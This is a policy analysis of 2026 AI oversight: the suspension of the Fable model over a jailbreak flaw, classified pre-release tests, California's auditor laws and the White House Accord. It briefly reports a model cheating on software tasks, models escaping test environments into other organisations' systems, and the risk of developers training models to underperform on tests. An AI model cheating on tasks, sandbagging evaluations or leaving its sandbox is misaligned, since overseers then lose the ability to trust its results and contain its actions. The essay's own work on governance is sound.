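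Suppose each day of suspension does 1 unit of harm, and there is a 2% chance that a flaw will let attackers do 500 units of harm unless the model goes offline. The expected harm from the flaw is 10 units, so officials can justify up to ten days of suspension even though the flaw is probably harmless. If tests on the third day cut the chance to 0.1%, the expected harm falls to half a unit, less than that of another day of suspension, and officials should restore access at once.

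It can be right to suspend a model on thin evidence, but only if someone then checks the evidence quickly and has the authority to end the suspension. In Fable's case, the decisive test was whether weaker models already on sale could do the same thing, and Anthropic claimed on the first evening that they could. Government testers could probably have confirmed or refuted that claim within days, though some of the 19 days went to training and testing the new filter.

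Using export controls made the suspension broader than it needed to be. Export controls restrict foreigners, but Americans can use a way around a safeguard just as easily. A directive aimed at the flaw could have ordered Anthropic to restrict the risky functions for everyone until it had a fix, while leaving the rest of Fable available.

Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants the law to set out a transparent process for doing so. It is also drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale has four criteria: how far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. With agreed scores, officials could reserve emergency suspensions for the worst cases. But the companies writing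 the scale will want their own models' flaws to score low, so someone else should do the scoring.

### A framework that few people have read

The administration met its 1 August deadline for the testing framework. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the administration had not disclosed the document or the measures it would use. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that it also would not say who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it. CBS News found the framework still unpublished on 10 September, and there was no sign of a public version by early December.

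The order classifies the tests, which makes sense. A developer who knew the exact questions could train a model to do badly on them and so stay below the threshold, and a hostile government that saw them could learn which abilities worry American officials most. These reasons don't apply to how long a review lasts, who makes the final decision, or how a company can contest it, and the White House could publish those details now.

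In September, more than 25 groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish its framework for reviewing AI models before release. The White House had shown the document to selected technology companies but generally left out smaller and open-source developers, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). The groups argued that this strengthens the biggest companies, which can plan their tests and launch dates around rules that everyone else has to guess.

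This is plausible, though nobody has yet shown that a small firm lost business because of it. Few small firms now build models that hack well enough to reach the threshold. But Ball points out that abilities that take enormous computing power today will take much less within 18 months, so more firms will soon reach the threshold. Open-source developers most need to know the rules in advance, because they can't withdraw a model and add a filter once people have downloaded it.

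The framework is also narrow, because the classified tests under the order cover only hacking ability. METR, a non-profit evaluator, caught the most powerful GPT-5.6 model cheating on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same setting. Such cheating could matter a great deal once companies trust these models to work unsupervised, but it would not make a model "covered".

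### Testing for America first

The White House reportedly asked two developers to let US agencies test their newest models ahead of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI was an experienced tester, and had been among the outside groups that tested Fable's safeguards before the June launch.

American officials understandably want to hear first about a flaw that could expose American systems. But the request risks wasting a good second opinion from Britain's institute (AISI), which the journalist David Sanger judges to be far larger and more powerful than its US counterpart (Sanger, 2026, *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*). If each country's testers missed one serious flaw in five, and their misses were independent, only one in 25 would get past both. If the US tests first, either the release is delayed or AISI has little time to test before it. The two agencies could avoid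 both problems by testing at the same time and agreeing to tell each other about serious flaws immediately.

### Auditing the company instead of the model

Ball would rather have outsiders examine the company that builds the models. He argues that developers release many models and may soon update them daily, so requiring approval for each one will either prove unworkable or stop useful updates. The FDA faced the same problem with medical software and responded with change plans. Companies also use powerful models internally for months before anyone outside sees them, and a review tied to public release misses that period.

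Recent incidents support him on the last point. Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which its models got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Meta and OpenAI have reported similar incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. An approval step before release comes too late to prevent an accident during testing. Testing the public version of a model also wouldn't have revealed that Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off for its contractors for 11 months, but an auditor who could inspect the company's systems might have found that in a week.

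Ball wants private bodies, often called independent verification organisations, to do this work under government licence. They could pay enough to attract experts, buy computing power quickly, and perhaps win the trust of foreign regulators who would not accept a US agency's findings. At first they would check whether a company follows its own safety framework. Ball concedes that a company could pass by promising little, but argues that the companies currently know most about what a good framework contains and that standards would improve with experience.

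Even so, an audit can't do everything a model test does. A company with excellent procedures can still build a model that is unexpectedly good at attacking power grids, and an auditor who visits once a year may not find out until after the launch. Ball accepts that the security agencies should keep testing models for the threats they know best.

### California's auditors

California has gone furthest towards creating this profession. On 9 September Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405. From 2029, AB 1405 requires anyone who carries out a covered AI audit, which checks the controls a company needs to comply with state law, to register with the state. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, auditors may not review their own earlier work, must keep their reports for ten years, and may not assign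 anyone to an audit who was responsible for the same matter at the audited company in the previous 12 months.

SB 813 lets the state give auditors with proven expertise in AI risk a higher, optional designation as independent verification organisations. The state can suspend an organisation for conflicts of interest or for misrepresenting its findings. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gave the state until 2028 to write the criteria. Nine days after signing the bill, Newsom ordered officials to finish them by 1 May 2027. He also asked for advice on placing auditors permanently inside frontier AI companies.

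Companies don't have to hire any of these auditors, but lawmakers originally planned to give strong legal protection to those that did. One version, described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025), would have given developers immunity from civil lawsuits over harm caused by a certified model. Another, described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have made courts presume that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise.

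Under the final law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit. Lawmakers were right to drop immunity, because it would have let a private company paid by the developer give up other people's right to sue. But the law is vague about what a developer still gains from an audit. The clause also refers to the audit having taken place, not to its result, so courts will have to decide how much credit a company deserves for an audit that went badly.

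Amendments in August also removed a proposed state commission and a plan for state-written safety standards. The software trade group BSA welcomed those cuts but still opposed the bill as premature. It argued that separate California rules would add to a patchwork of regulation while national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both laws and called on Congress to make safety requirements mandatory nationwide.

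### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. It commits the companies to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. They cover hacking, biological and chemical threats, and models that get into computer systems in unintended ways.
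2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

The design is sensible and familiar from banking, but it is voluntary. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that the document sets no penalties and assigns no agency to supervise it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

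On 3 December the companies and the administration agreed on deadlines, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December each company is to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same day. The auditors will start work up to a month before they have a minimum standard to audit against. This is a small problem if they help write a demanding standard, but it would matter more if the companies wrote it alone.

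Sanger compares the Accord with the voluntary pledges that President Biden obtained from many of the same companies in 2023. He points out that drug makers can't approve their own drugs and Boeing can't certify its own planes. Ben Buchanan helped write those pledges and has since consulted for Anthropic and other firms. He told Sanger that the Biden administration knew pledges would not be enough and followed them with an executive order, which Trump later revoked.

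Sanger does see one improvement over 2023. As he understands it, the companies have agreed to embed outside experts who can blow the whistle. Other accounts of the text describe a weaker arrangement, in which an auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board.

### Who pays, what standard, and what happens next

An audit's value depends on who hires the auditor, what the auditor measures, and what happens after a bad report. The table covers these three points for the government's review of models.

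| | Government review of a model | California audit | Accord audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the reviewer | The government | The company, from registered auditors | The company |
| Who pays the reviewer | Mostly the government | The company, at market rates | The company |
| Standard | Unpublished | State law, tested by the auditor's own methods | The companies' own controls, with minimum standards due in January |
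| After a bad result | The government may delay release | No automatic penalty, but possible evidence in court | The board committee has the problem fixed |

SB 813 lets a verification organisation take money from the company it assesses, but bars any payment that depends on the result. The auditor still has a financial reason to be lenient, because it wants to be hired again. Suppose a client brings an auditor $2 million a year in profit, and a harsh report would lose that client for five years, a loss of $10 million. A soft report would cost the auditor money only if a later disaster exposed it. If the chance of that is 5%, an auditor who cared only about money would write the soft report unless exposure would cost it more than $200 million.

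Most auditors care about more than money, and losing a state designation would hurt them. But California's threat of suspension applies only to auditors who seek the designation, and the Accord has no equivalent. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* counts a company's freedom to choose an unlicensed auditor as an advantage because it avoids the delays of government licensing. That freedom does save time, but it also lets a company shop for a lenient auditor. A public body could instead assign auditors from an approved list and replace them every few years, while companies still pay for the audits.

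The standards are weak in both schemes. A Californian auditor checks compliance with state law, and the main state law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires large developers to write and follow their own safety framework. An auditor can catch a company that breaks its promises, which would be valuable, but the company can avoid a bad report by promising less, as Anthropic did in February when it dropped its general commitment to pause. The Accord has no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so two companies could both pass after very different examinations.

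The consequences are weaker still. SB 813 requires a Californian verification organisation to report to the state each year on its methods, governance and funding, but not on what it found at any company. Under the Accord, the findings go to the company's board, whose members have a duty to its shareholders. The Cato Institute reports that some hope the Federal Trade Commission, which acts against companies that deceive consumers, could punish a company for breaking a public commitment. That might work against a company that never hired an auditor, but it would be much harder to prove that a company's controls were not "robust".

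The companies could fix much of this in the minimum standards due in January. They could list the findings that require a company to hold back a model or stop using it internally, and let the auditor take those findings directly to CAISI if the board does not act within a set number of days. They could also publish a summary of every audit. The government would then have a reason to give companies with clean audits a shorter pre-release review with a fixed deadline, and to focus its limited staff on the models and companies that worry it most.
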